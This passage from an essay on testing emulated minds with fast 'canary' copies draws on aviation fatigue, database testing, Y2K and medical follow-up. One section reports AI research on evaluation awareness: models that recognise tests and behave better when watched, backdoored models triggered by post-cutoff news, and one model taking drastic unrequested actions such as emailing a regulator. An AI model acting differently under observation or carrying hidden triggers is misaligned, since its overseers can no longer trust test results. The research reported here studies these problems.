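| The Comet lost near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| The Comet lost near Naples | No | 900 |

Very little of the Naples aircraft was recovered from the seabed, so investigators could only say that what they found was consistent with fatigue.

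De Havilland had already used the same fuselage for a strength test. The rules required 1.33 times the normal pressure, and the company went to twice the normal pressure to be safe. Stress concentrated at the corners of the Comet's nearly square windows, where the overload permanently changed the metal, a process called cold-working, and made it more resistant to fatigue. The fatigue test therefore measured the life of a fuselage whose weakest points had been strengthened, and no aircraft in service had received this treatment.

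The water tank test also packed flights into a short time, but it exposed the weakness because the investigators used an ordinary aircraft, so the cycling itself wasn't at fault. From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

Operators of digital minds could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a copy copes well with a month of hostile questioning. Because it did well, they save its state and start the canaries from there, but they start the billion copies in the main population from the original template. The questioning may have taught the tested copy how to handle pressure, which the main population would not have learned. Operators should start the canaries and the population from the same saved file, which is easy because digital minds can be copied.

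### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a flight attendant was swept out and killed and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed the aircraft on Maui.

The failure began in a lap joint, where adhesive and rivets hold together two overlapping sheets of the aircraft's skin. In its summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, blames the airline's maintenance programme for not detecting that the adhesive had separated and the metal had fatigue damage.

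This aircraft was aging in two ways, through the number of flights it made and through corrosion over time. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that it had made almost 90,000 takeoffs in 19 years, or about 13 a day, and had spent more than 35,000 hours in the air, or roughly 23 minutes a flight. *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988* quotes the NTSB's findings that Aloha operated in a "harsh corrosion environment" and that its 737s were accumulating flights faster than any other operator's.

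A test rig can speed up pressure cycles but not calendar time. A rig that pressurized a new fuselage once every three minutes would complete 90,000 cycles in about six months. Its joints would have had only those months indoors to corrode and come unstuck, compared with 19 years of sea air. *Practical Investigation of Aircraft Pressure Cabin MSD and Corrosion* (Wanhill, Hattenberg and colleagues, 2001) examined joints from five airliners that had been in service and from a full-scale test of a Fokker 100. The test took place indoors, and its joints had cracks but no corrosion. Some of the cracks in the service aircraft had also started without help from corrosion, so cycling tests aren't always misleading, but they miss damage that needs both cycles and time.

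Speeding up a canary adds subjective time faster, much as flying an aircraft more often adds flights, but it doesn't add calendar time. Anything that decays by the calendar, such as a storage drive or a file format that newer software no longer reads properly, has only days in which to go wrong. A flaw that appears when an old mind depends on old storage would not appear in the fast canaries, whose storage is new, or in a new copy on old hardware. Only copies that had aged in both subjective and calendar time would show it, and in a population running at human speed, all of them would do so at about the same time.

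### What TigerBeetle's simulator missed

Escobar and Meeker separate tests that look for weaknesses under extreme conditions from tests that predict how long a product will last. TigerBeetle's database simulator does the first kind of testing. An independent check by Kingsbury, which TigerBeetle paid for, showed that even a very thorough search for weaknesses can have gaps. Kingsbury tested groups of three to six machines running at ordinary speed. He crashed and paused the machines, cut their network connections, changed their clocks, damaged their files and upgraded their software while they were working.

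He found seven crashes and two errors in the data the database returned. One of the errors was serious. Searches for records that matched two conditions, such as a particular ledger and a particular code, often left out some of the matches. In one test, a search 281 seconds after the start returned one transfer instead of nine.

Four of TigerBeetle's own automated testers ran searches like these, and all four missed the fault. Two never combined conditions. The other two, including the main simulator, did, but the artificial records they generated happened to sit next to one another in every index. The faulty code ran only when the database had to jump between scattered records. Running the simulator for longer would not have helped, because the records would have been just as orderly. Once the engineers made the records unpredictable, the tester reproduced the fault quickly.

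Another gap came from making the test too harsh. The simulator corrupted whole sectors of a disk, which the database detected and repaired using checksums, numbers that show whether stored data has changed. Kingsbury flipped single bits instead. Some were in unused space that the checksums did not cover, so the damaged data passed the check. The server then shut down when it found data in space that should have been empty. The simulator never produced this milder but more dangerous damage. A canary trial that exposed minds only to extreme provocation might similarly miss the effects of a small, ordinary annoyance.

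A third weakness was that the simulator did not test speed. In one of Kingsbury's tests, the loss of a single machine raised the shortest response times from under a millisecond to ten seconds. The database still gave correct answers, but very late. TigerBeetle has since added speed tests to its simulator.

Kingsbury gives TigerBeetle's simulation and other automated tests much of the credit for how well the database performed otherwise. The database survived almost every kind of file damage he tried, and most of his findings were crashes or delays, with few wrong answers. He says his own method can't show that no faults remain, but it used a different source of data and a separate model of the right answers, so it could catch faults the simulator couldn't.

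Three of the crashes happened during database upgrades, which TigerBeetle's automated tests did not cover. One occurred when an operator installed two upgrades within about 20 seconds. Fast canaries would have a similar gap, because running them faster does not make software updates come out faster. With weekly updates, a population running at human speed for three years would go through about 156 updates, while canaries covering the same three years in 11 days would go through one or two.

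## What happens when the canary runs faster than the world around it?

Running a canary faster doesn't speed up software updates or anything else outside its computer. To a canary running at 100 times human speed, a person on the phone seems to take 40 seconds to say each word. If a client answers an email within two hours, the canary waits more than eight subjective days for the reply. After three subjective years, or 11 clock days, it has seen 11 issues of a daily newspaper.

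Physical work has the same problem. Hanson expects a faster emulation to find a proportionally smaller body natural to control, about a millimetre tall at 1,000 times human speed. By the same rule, a canary running at 100 times human speed would suit a body less than two centimetres tall, for which gravity seems weaker and wind stronger. An emulation that will drive an ordinary forklift can't practise for the job at that speed in such a small body.

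The later copies avoid these difficulties if they run at about the same speed as the people and machines they work with. The operators of a fast canary have to either leave it mostly alone, feed it recordings of real inputs, or build a simulated world that runs at its speed.

### Solitude and recordings

A canary is easy to run in isolation, and this is enough to expose flaws that need only computation to appear, such as a step counter that overflows. But an isolated canary does little of the work that later copies will do. Its memory fills with its own thoughts, and it never deals with a difficult client.

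Recorded inputs are more realistic. They suit jobs made up of independent tasks, such as reading X-rays, where the next X-ray doesn't depend on what the canary said about the last one. The operators would need a large archive, since 1,000 canaries at 100 times human speed do as much work as 100,000 human readers.

A recorded conversation soon stops making sense if the canary's replies differ from the original ones. Suppose a client once asked whether to sign a contract, was told yes, and wrote back to say it was done. If the canary advises against signing, the next message will still say the contract is signed, as if the client had ignored the advice. After a subjective year of this, the canary would have good reason to think that people don't listen to it.

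In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by cutting each conversation off after a user's message and having an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases, with identifying details removed.

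When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. They predicted the rates themselves less accurately. For GPT-5.4 they were not clearly more accurate than assuming no change, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues say that their method may not capture how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns. World events, new tools and the seasons also change what people write, and very rare failures will probably not appear in the sample. Each reply comes from a fresh copy of the model, so the method also doesn't test how a copy behaves after running for a long time.

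Recordings seem to stay useful for a while. When the researchers replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That result is for chat, and they warn against assuming it would hold after a large change in what the models can do. They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and its successor. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation, but a canary running an exact copy of the model in the wrong surroundings could clearly give the wrong answer.

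### A simulated world

In a simulated world, the canary's partners run as fast as it does. AI models could play the clients, or other fast emulations could play colleagues in virtual reality. Hanson says such meetings work well when signal delays are shorter than reaction times. At 100 times human speed, a person who normally reacts in 0.2 seconds would react in two milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre can travel 200 kilometres and back in that time, so distance is hardly an obstacle.

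It is hard to know what to include in the simulated world around a sped-up canary. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) describes the same difficulty for database engineers who test in simulated time. They have to replace outside systems with imitations, so the connections to the real systems go untested, and each imitation covers only the behaviour that its author knows about. The article quotes Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB's simulator, as saying that it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulation that seems to test a great deal but explores very little. Most of his team's effort went into finding out what their tests had missed.

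Someone writing a simulated client would probably remember to make some clients angry and others confused. But real people also change in response to the system they are dealing with. They may become dependent on it, learn to manipulate it, or gradually talk it into sharing a false belief. A simulated client does these things only if its writer thought of them or the model playing the client happens to do them.

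No small trial can reproduce the effects of the full population. If 1,000 canaries recommend the same share, their clients may do well, but a billion copies recommending it would move the price. The copies would also change wages, laws, the news and what clients expect, and they would spend much of their time dealing with one another. As the Grok agents in the simulated towns showed, the other agents around a mind can strongly affect how it behaves. To rehearse three years of a billion copies, the operators would have to run a billion copies for three subjective years, which is the exposure the trial is supposed to avoid.

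A simulated world that runs faster than real time also can't rely on live data. Emergence World's towns, for example, use real weather and news, so anyone running them ahead of the calendar would have to invent both.

### Setting the clock forward

Dates are partly an exception, because a computer's clock is easy to change. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers tested for this by setting clocks to the last minutes of 1999 and letting them run past midnight. They also tested other awkward dates, such as 29 February 2000.

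These tests found real faults, including some that nobody would have guessed from reading one program at a time. Chrysler set the clocks in a whole assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999. According to its chairman, Robert Eaton, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the system that recorded working hours also failed. In February 1999, during a test at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, a technician changed the date by mistake on a computer in the live system that monitored the plant, and staff needed about seven hours to restore it.

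Other faults got past the testers:

- Thousands of British card terminals stopped working on 28 December 1999 because they looked a few days ahead and couldn't handle dates in the new year. A test that began at midnight on 31 December would have started too late.
- A hospital computer in Sheffield began to get pregnant women's ages wrong in January 2000. It never crashed, so the error lasted until May, and 154 women received the wrong result from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome.
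- Some programmers had repaired the two-digit year by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Their programs passed every test set in January 2000 and failed on 1 January 2020.

How much harm the testing prevented is uncertain, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures.

If a fast canary's simulated calendar keeps pace with its subjective time, it gets a similar test without extra work, passing through three years of dates in 11 real days. The calendar has to cover the right dates, though, and catching a flaw like the Zune's would require the end of a leap year. Real security certificates would still expire according to the real date, so the operators would have to simulate those too.

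A canary that runs ahead of the world can't be tested on real events that haven't happened yet. In 2024, researchers trained language models to behave normally until they saw news from after their training data ended. A mind might develop a similar reaction by accident, to a war, a scientific discovery or the death of the person it was scanned from. Operators can invent news, which would catch a flaw triggered by a general type of event, such as any election, but not one triggered by a particular event that nobody expects.

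A canary run at ordinary speed would do no better. Over three years it would experience three years of real events, but the population would experience the same events on the same days. A canary can be older than later copies, but it can't reach future events sooner than they do.

### False alarms

Besides passing when it should fail, a canary can fail when the template is sound, because of a condition that the later copies would never encounter.

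Solitude is the most obvious cause. Some of the Mars-500 crew struggled even though they had company, and a canary left alone until the age of three would be isolated for more than twice as long as their mission lasted. Monotony is a milder version of the problem. If the operators can write only 50 simulated clients, the canary may know all their stories by heart within a few months. If it then becomes careless or withdrawn, the operators can learn little from its decline about copies with varied work. Errors in the simulated world could also do harm, for example if a colleague forgets every conversation or a bill that the canary has paid keeps coming back.

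Tests of AI systems already produce false alarms. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares whether six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, but a gap in the same direction for every model is hard to dismiss.

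Crude test scenarios can cause a false alarm for one model and a miss for another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examined audits in which one AI model plays the user and the surroundings and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. In the crude audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when the scenario combined written evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. More realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the crude audits stated them openly, but complied more often when the realistic audits hid the harm in routine work.

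If serious late flaws are rare, most of a fast trial's alarms may be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that one template in ten has such a flaw, and that the trial catches 90% of these but also fails 20% of sound templates. Out of 100 templates, it would fail nine flawed ones and 18 sound ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Operators who have seen several false alarms may ignore the next real one.

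Operators can check an alarm by restarting the canary from a state saved before its decline and running it in a different simulated world. If it breaks down at about the same age in both worlds, the fault is probably in the mind or in something it experienced before the save. They could also run an older template in the same world, if copies of that template have already lived that long without trouble. The first generation of digital minds would have no such template.

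### When the mind recognises the test

A canary might also work out that it is in a trial and behave differently for that reason. Nobody can measure this in emulated people, but researchers have measured it many times in AI models.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three closed-model families did best. A similar study in 2025 had found scores of up to 83%, though with different transcripts. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of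 real conversations. Tests were often recognizable from exam-style questions and other features of their format.

Models are less consistent in mentioning, unprompted, that they are being tested. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did so in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models showed such reasoning in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. Counting these remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs inside the model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation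 as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

The direction of the effect seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its behaviour substantially. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61.3% of the time. The figure fell to 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which could make ignoring the warning look like the right answer.

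Some newer models may behave differently when a task mentions a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, on a task that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of other research, calls the evidence mixed. One study of open models found that recognising a test had little effect, while other studies found that it made models refuse more requests or take fewer hidden actions.

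Outside evaluators have already faced this problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A long canary trial gives a mind more time to notice that its world is simulated than any of these tests did. If the simulation contains a clue that the canary has a 0.1% chance of spotting on any day, 67% of canaries will have spotted it within three subjective years. This matters little when testing for flaws in the machinery, because a counter overflows and a connection drifts whatever the mind believes, but it matters a great deal when testing honesty, loyalty and obedience. A copy that behaves well only while it thinks someone is checking could pass all three years without a fault, and its successors would start to misbehave once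 they were sure that their clients were real.

### Making the simulated world more convincing

The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates a model's suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial surroundings. If a real user would set the same odd task, the model would be just as suspicious in real use, and the test would still be fair. Artificial surroundings are the more serious problem because they never occur in real use.

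Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the audit's surroundings more realistic. Before each step, their system wrote several versions of the next message, asked another instance of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and used the version that instance rated most convincing. They then showed the model one audit and one real conversation and asked which looked more real. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the audit half the time.

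| Model | Audits judged more real than a real conversation, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improvement is real but leaves a large gap, especially for the two models that started lowest. Greater realism also made the audits less focused on the behaviour they were meant to test, most of all for GPT-5.5.

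Williams and colleagues came much closer to parity when they imitated the tools that a programming agent uses. They gave the imitation a record of the original session, the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model was asked to pick out the real session, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids. This worked because there was a real past session to copy, and no such record exists for a canary's third year.

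OpenAI also recommends that tests match real runs in length and mix of tasks, and it built new tests from incidents it had seen. Models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. But the work has to be repeated because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains, a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Operators who reuse a simulated world for each new template should expect it to become less convincing.

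### What speed can and cannot catch

The table shows how these limits apply to the five kinds of late failure. The middle column is for a canary that is an exact copy of the template and whose simulated calendar keeps pace with its subjective time.

| Kind of failure | Does a faster canary catch it? | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed age | Yes, if the flaw depends on subjective time | Flaws that depend on clock hours, as in the HPE drives |
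| Accumulated exposure | Yes, for errors in the computation itself, such as rounding. Otherwise only if the simulated world supplies the same kinds of experience | Harm that builds up through real partners or through the effects of the full population |
| A rare trigger | Only if the simulated world contains the trigger | Triggers that nobody thought to include, and very rare ones. A trigger that comes up once in 10 million mind-days has a 10% chance of appearing while 1,000 canaries live to the age of three |
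| A calendar date | Only if the simulated calendar reaches the date | Reactions to events that have not happened yet, which no canary can catch |
| Damage with late symptoms | Yes, if the damage is already in the template and the symptoms take subjective time to appear. Otherwise only if the simulated world contains the damaging event | Damage from updates or messages that the operators send after the trial |

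## What protects against failures that no advance run reveals?

Some late failures will get past even a well-run fast canary, but operators can still limit how many copies such a failure reaches and how long it goes unnoticed. Airlines already do this for aircraft, telephone companies for programs, and hospitals for patients. Nobody has tried it on digital minds, so we can only infer how each measure would work for them.

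### An age limit

The most direct measure is to forbid any copy from running past the subjective age that the canaries have reached. If the oldest canaries have run for two subjective years, a copy that reaches two years has to stop until the canaries have run longer. The operators don't need to know what goes wrong at later ages, because no ordinary copy reaches those ages before the canaries do.

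The FAA limits how much an American airliner may fly. An old aircraft can have many small fatigue cracks in similar places at once. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) explains that inspectors can't reliably find these cracks, which can join and grow so fast that the structure fails before the next inspection. Mechanics often found them by luck, for example while preparing an aircraft for painting. The FAA therefore required manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for each model, the number of flights or flight hours up to which tests and analysis show that this damage will not occur. An airline may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless the FAA approves a higher one based on new evidence.

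To support a proposed flight limit for a new aircraft model, engineers load and unload an airframe on the ground for at least twice that many simulated flights. Airlines may start flying the model before the test is over, but no aircraft may make more than half the flights the test airframe has completed so far. The test airframe is very close to a canary that runs ahead of the main population, with a safety factor of two.

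Suppose 1,000 canary minds all reach the age of three without a failure. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of copies could still fail by that age, which is 3 million out of a billion. If the operators apply the same factor here and stop every copy at 18 months, that upper bound falls by a factor of 2^k, where k is the Weibull shape parameter that describes how steeply the risk rises with age.

| How the risk changes with age | Most failures in a billion copies by age three | By 18 months |
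|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| Rising (k = 3) | 3 million | 375,000 |
| Rising very steeply (k = 10) | 3 million | About 2,900 |

Halving the limit protects well if most copies would fail at about the same old age, but poorly if the risk is there from the start.

How much the limit interrupts work depends on how fast the canaries run. If they run at least twice as fast as the population, no copy ever reaches half their age, so the limit never applies. If both run at the same speed and the canaries have a 30-day head start, the copies reach the limit on day 60, when they are 30 days old and the canaries are 60 days old. From then on the limit rises by half a day per day, so the copies can work only half the time.

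The FAA estimated that the limit would force airlines to retire one aircraft over 20 years, at a cost of about $3.8 million, and would save $9.8 million by nearly ending emergency repair orders for this kind of damage. Several airlines still objected that such cracking had not directly caused a catastrophic accident since the Aloha Airlines flight of 1988. The FAA answered that structures had failed in flight since then, and that it had issued about 100 orders dealing with the problem, a quarter of them too urgent to wait for public comment.

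The cost is low because aircraft have been flying for decades. Some manufacturers planned to set limits 33% to 180% above the original design life because they had long service records to support them. A new kind of mind would have no such records, so its limit would be short.

An operator who wants a higher limit has to start testing well before copies reach the current one. *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), FAA guidance updated in July 2026, advises allowing perhaps four years for the additional testing. Aircraft can be grounded during the tests, but a paused emulation would miss months or years of its friends' lives, and its clients would have to find someone else. These losses would put operators under pressure to raise the limit without the evidence. Before FAA regulation, aircraft manufacturers often chose their design goals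 for sales and marketing reasons.

### Inspecting the oldest first

Copies don't have to stop at a fixed age if operators can detect problems developing in the oldest ones. The FAA's *Continuing Structural Integrity Program for Airplanes* (2008) recommends that, unless better information is available, extra inspections start by the time the most-used aircraft of a model reaches half its design goal. Engineers inspect the aircraft with the most flights most closely and sometimes take one apart. Military operators may also fly the first few aircraft of a type more intensively so that they age ahead of the others, although so few aircraft provide little data.

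"Oldest" can mean several things. The British armed forces count a fleet as ageing once its leading aircraft has used up half its design life on any recorded measure, such as flying hours or landings. MASAAG, a group that advises them on aircraft structures, notes that this rule proved difficult to apply and that a simpler threshold of 15 calendar years was proposed.

A copy of a digital mind could likewise be young in subjective time but have met more clients, or received more updates, than any canary. A strict rule would limit every measure, which would undo much of the benefit of running canaries fast. Canaries that reach three subjective years in 11 days would clear other copies to run for only 11 days of calendar time. Operators would have to decide which kinds of ageing matter, and the rule would protect them only if they chose correctly.

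Inspection also fails if the inspectors can't see the damage. According to Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, the Aloha aircraft was already in a group of heavily used 737s receiving extra inspections under a Boeing programme.

A more general weakness of age limits is that they help only when failures become more likely with age. WBDG, an American reference site for building engineers, quotes the conclusion of Nowlan and Heap, who studied airline maintenance in the 1970s, that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". Most of the aircraft parts they analysed did not become more likely to fail as they got old, so replacing them achieved nothing. Fatigue in an airframe was an exception. If a mind's late failures come mainly from rare triggers, an age limit would take a lot of work and prevent few of them.

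### Resets

Operators can postpone a failure that builds up with use by restarting the program. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) describes this practice at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where operators shut a program down in an orderly way and immediately restart it in a clean internal state. A server meant to run forever restarts when it is least busy. A long calculation restarts from a checkpoint, a state saved earlier, so it loses only the work done since. AT&T used the method in a system that collected billing data.

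In Garg, Huang and colleagues' *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, checkpoints limit the loss after a failure, restarts make a failure less likely, and a program can use both. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995) write in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* that restarting prevents a crash "or at least postpones" it, since the program begins to age again at once.

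A restart also takes time, so operators must choose how often to do it. Huang and colleagues worked out the conditions under which restarting is worthwhile. Dohi extended their model in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time.

A simplified version shows how the choice works. Measure all costs in days of a copy's work. A reset costs r, a failure costs f, and the operators reset each copy every τ days. Resets then cost r/τ per day. If failure ages follow a Weibull distribution and few copies fail between resets, failures cost about f × τ^(k−1)/η^k per day, where η is the age by which 63% of copies would have failed. A longer interval makes the first cost smaller and, if k is above 1, the second one larger. Their sum is lowest when

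τ = η × (r / ((k − 1) × f))^(1/k)

In this example, η is three years, k is 3 and each failure loses 1,000 days of work. If a reset takes one day, the best interval between resets is 87 days, and resets and failures together use up 1.7% of the copy's time. If a reset takes 30 days because the copy has to relearn its job, the best interval is 270 days and the loss is about 17%. Without resets, a copy would fail after about 978 days on average, so failures would lose more work than the copy did.

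When k is 1, there is no best reset interval, because failures do the same harm however often operators reset, and every reset is wasted. Resets therefore don't help with rare triggers, which have a constant hazard rate. They also don't help with failures triggered by a date, since the date is the same after a restart, or with flaws that act before the first reset. The formula also requires values for η and k, which operators of a new template don't have. A cautious operator could instead reset copies well before they reach the age of the oldest healthy canary, which makes the reset a form of age limit.

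### What a mind loses in a reset

A server loses almost nothing of value when it restarts, because its customers' records are in a database and what it discards is mostly clutter, such as memory it failed to release. In a brain, the same connections store both the damage and the learning. Restoring an emulation to last year's state removes any cynicism it has since picked up from difficult clients, but also everything it has since learned about them.

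Hanson's surgeon loses only a day's memories when the employer replaces a tired copy with a rested one. A lawyer replaced this way after two years on one case would lose their knowledge of the case. Operators could ask the old copy to write notes for its successor, but these would preserve facts much better than skills like surgery, which people can't learn just by reading.

Resetting an AI agent only requires clearing its transcript and notes, but deciding what to clear is harder than it looks. If a false note is causing the problem, the problem will survive a reset that keeps the notes, while deleting them all loses the true ones too. Operators can separate the false notes from the true ones only if they know what to look for.

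Backups also have to go back far enough, because a recent one may already contain the harm, as Azure's did. Keeping the original template permanently avoids this if the template was sound, but restoring from it loses everything learned since copying.

An emulated person might regard a reset as a partial death, or refuse it. The cost in the formula leaves this out.

### Comparing copies with the original

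Operators can use stored states to check for drift as well as to undo it. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers how an institution run by advanced AI might keep the same goals for an extremely long time. Human institutions change partly because members die and successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An institution run by AI can store exact copies of a digital mind in many places, compare them, and replace any that are damaged. If nobody is sure what the founders meant, the institution can restart a stored mind from the founding period and ask it.

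The storage part of the argument is very strong. Suppose a template takes up 10^15 bits and each bit has a one in 10^12 chance of flipping in a year (an invented figure). A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a year. With three copies, the operators can compare them every year and take the majority value for each bit. An error then survives only if two copies flip the same bit in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 × 10^−24 per bit, or three in a billion for the whole template. Keeping the copies far apart protects against a fire or earthquake destroying all three.

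None of this stops a running mind from changing, because a mind that learns is supposed to differ from its original. Bit-by-bit comparison, which works well in storage, would mark every new memory as an error. Finnveden and colleagues treat goal drift as a separate problem. They mention an extreme remedy, preventing all reasoning that might plausibly change the mind's values, which would halt progress in philosophy.

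A milder check is to ask an old copy and a freshly started original the same questions and look for differences in what they value. For example, a copy that has handled insurance claims for three years might reject a claim that the original would pay. It may have become callous, or it may have learned to recognise fraud. The operators could give the original the old copy's reasons and see whether it then agrees. A persuasive old copy could get the original to accept a mistake, but a change that the original rejects even after hearing the reasons deserves a closer look.

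Comparison with the original can reveal only what went wrong after copying, because error correction also preserves any latent flaw in the original. Permanent stability also isn't obviously desirable. If the founders were wrong about something, an institution that checks every decision against their views will stay wrong.

### Staggered starts

If copies start on different days, the oldest act as canaries for the rest. HPE drives installed together in one server did not have this protection.

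Suppose a template has a flaw that takes effect after three subjective years and that no canary has revealed, and a billion copies run at human speed. After the first failure, the operators need 21 days to find the cause and repair every copy that is still working. The table compares three ways of starting the billion copies. In the third, the operators start 1,000 copies on the first day and double the number about every 18 days, reaching a billion after a year.

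| Schedule | Copies that fail on the first day of failures | Copies lost before the repair | Work forgone in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 1 billion | 1 billion | None |
| Evenly over a year | 2.7 million | 58 million | 500 million copy-years |
| Doubling every 18 days | About 1,000 | About 2,200 | 930 million copy-years |

The even schedule saves 94% of the copies but loses half of the first year's work. Doubling saves nearly all of them, because few copies are as old as the first ones, but most copies then start in the last weeks of the year. Large software companies release their updates in growing waves for the same reason. The third column is for the case where the repair works the first time and the operators don't pause any copies. If they paused every healthy copy at the first sign of trouble, they would lose far fewer.

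Staggering the release works better when the copies run fast. At 1,000 times human speed, only about 3 million copies on the even schedule would have started before the first failure, and the operators could cancel the rest. But an operator in Hanson's fast-growing economy would be unlikely to spread the release over a year.

Resets can undo the staggering of starting dates. If the operators restart all billion copies from the template on 1 January, the copies will have the same subjective age again and will reach the next fatal age together. The operators would need to stagger the resets too. Staggering does not protect against failures triggered by a calendar date or by a message that reaches every copy at once.

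### Following copies after release

Some medical treatments cause harm that appears years after the trial looked like a success. In 2000 a team in Paris reported that gene therapy had restored immune cells in two infants born without a working immune system, who were doing well ten months later. The treatment used a modified virus to insert a working gene into the children's blood-forming cells. Between two and almost six years after treatment, five of the 20 boys in the Paris trial and a similar trial in London developed leukaemia, and one died. In some cells the virus had inserted the gene beside another gene that can drive cell growth. The damage was there from the day of treatment, but it took years for one such cell's descendants to become a cancer.

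The FDA, the US medicines regulator, now recommends following patients for up to 15 years after treatments that insert genes into their DNA in this way, and for up to five years after some other treatments that mostly leave the DNA alone. In the 15-year follow-up, doctors examine patients every year for the first five years and contact them at least once a year for the other ten. They also take blood to check whether the descendants of one altered cell are taking over, which can show up before the patient feels ill.

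Long-term monitoring still finds delayed harms. In 2022 the FDA approved a gene therapy for a rare childhood brain disease that uses a newer virus designed to be safer. By 2024, doctors had found blood cancers in seven of the 67 boys treated in its trials, from 14 months to more than seven and a half years after treatment. In 2023 the FDA asked for lifelong monitoring of patients given certain cancer treatments made from their own immune cells. By the end of that year it had received 22 reports of a new T-cell cancer after more than 27,000 treatments in the US, a pattern too rare for any one hospital to notice, though it's unclear how many of these cancers the treatments caused.

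Operators of digital minds would need something similar, starting with a register that records each copy's template, starting date, updates and failures. Suppose a flaw makes one copy in 10,000 fail each year. A firm that runs 10,000 copies sees about one failure a year and blames bad luck. Across a billion copies there are about 274 failures a day, and anyone with the whole register could find out within days what the failed copies have in common. For the register to work, competing firms would have to share embarrassing reports, and emulated people might not want their breakdowns recorded.

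Operators would also need to keep the canaries running after the release and look for early signs of failure, as the blood tests do, rather than wait for breakdowns. Nobody yet knows what those signs would be in minds. The first copies to fail will still be harmed, and the method helps the others only if the operators can repair them. The organisation that keeps the register also has to outlast the longest delay it hopes to catch, which could be decades for minds running at human speed.

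### Searching for the flaw itself

In principle, the operators could find a latent flaw by inspecting the template on the first day. This is often practical for the software around a mind. An engineer can search the code for every counter and calculate when it will overflow. The repair then takes little work, because a 64-bit counter of milliseconds lasts about 584 million years.

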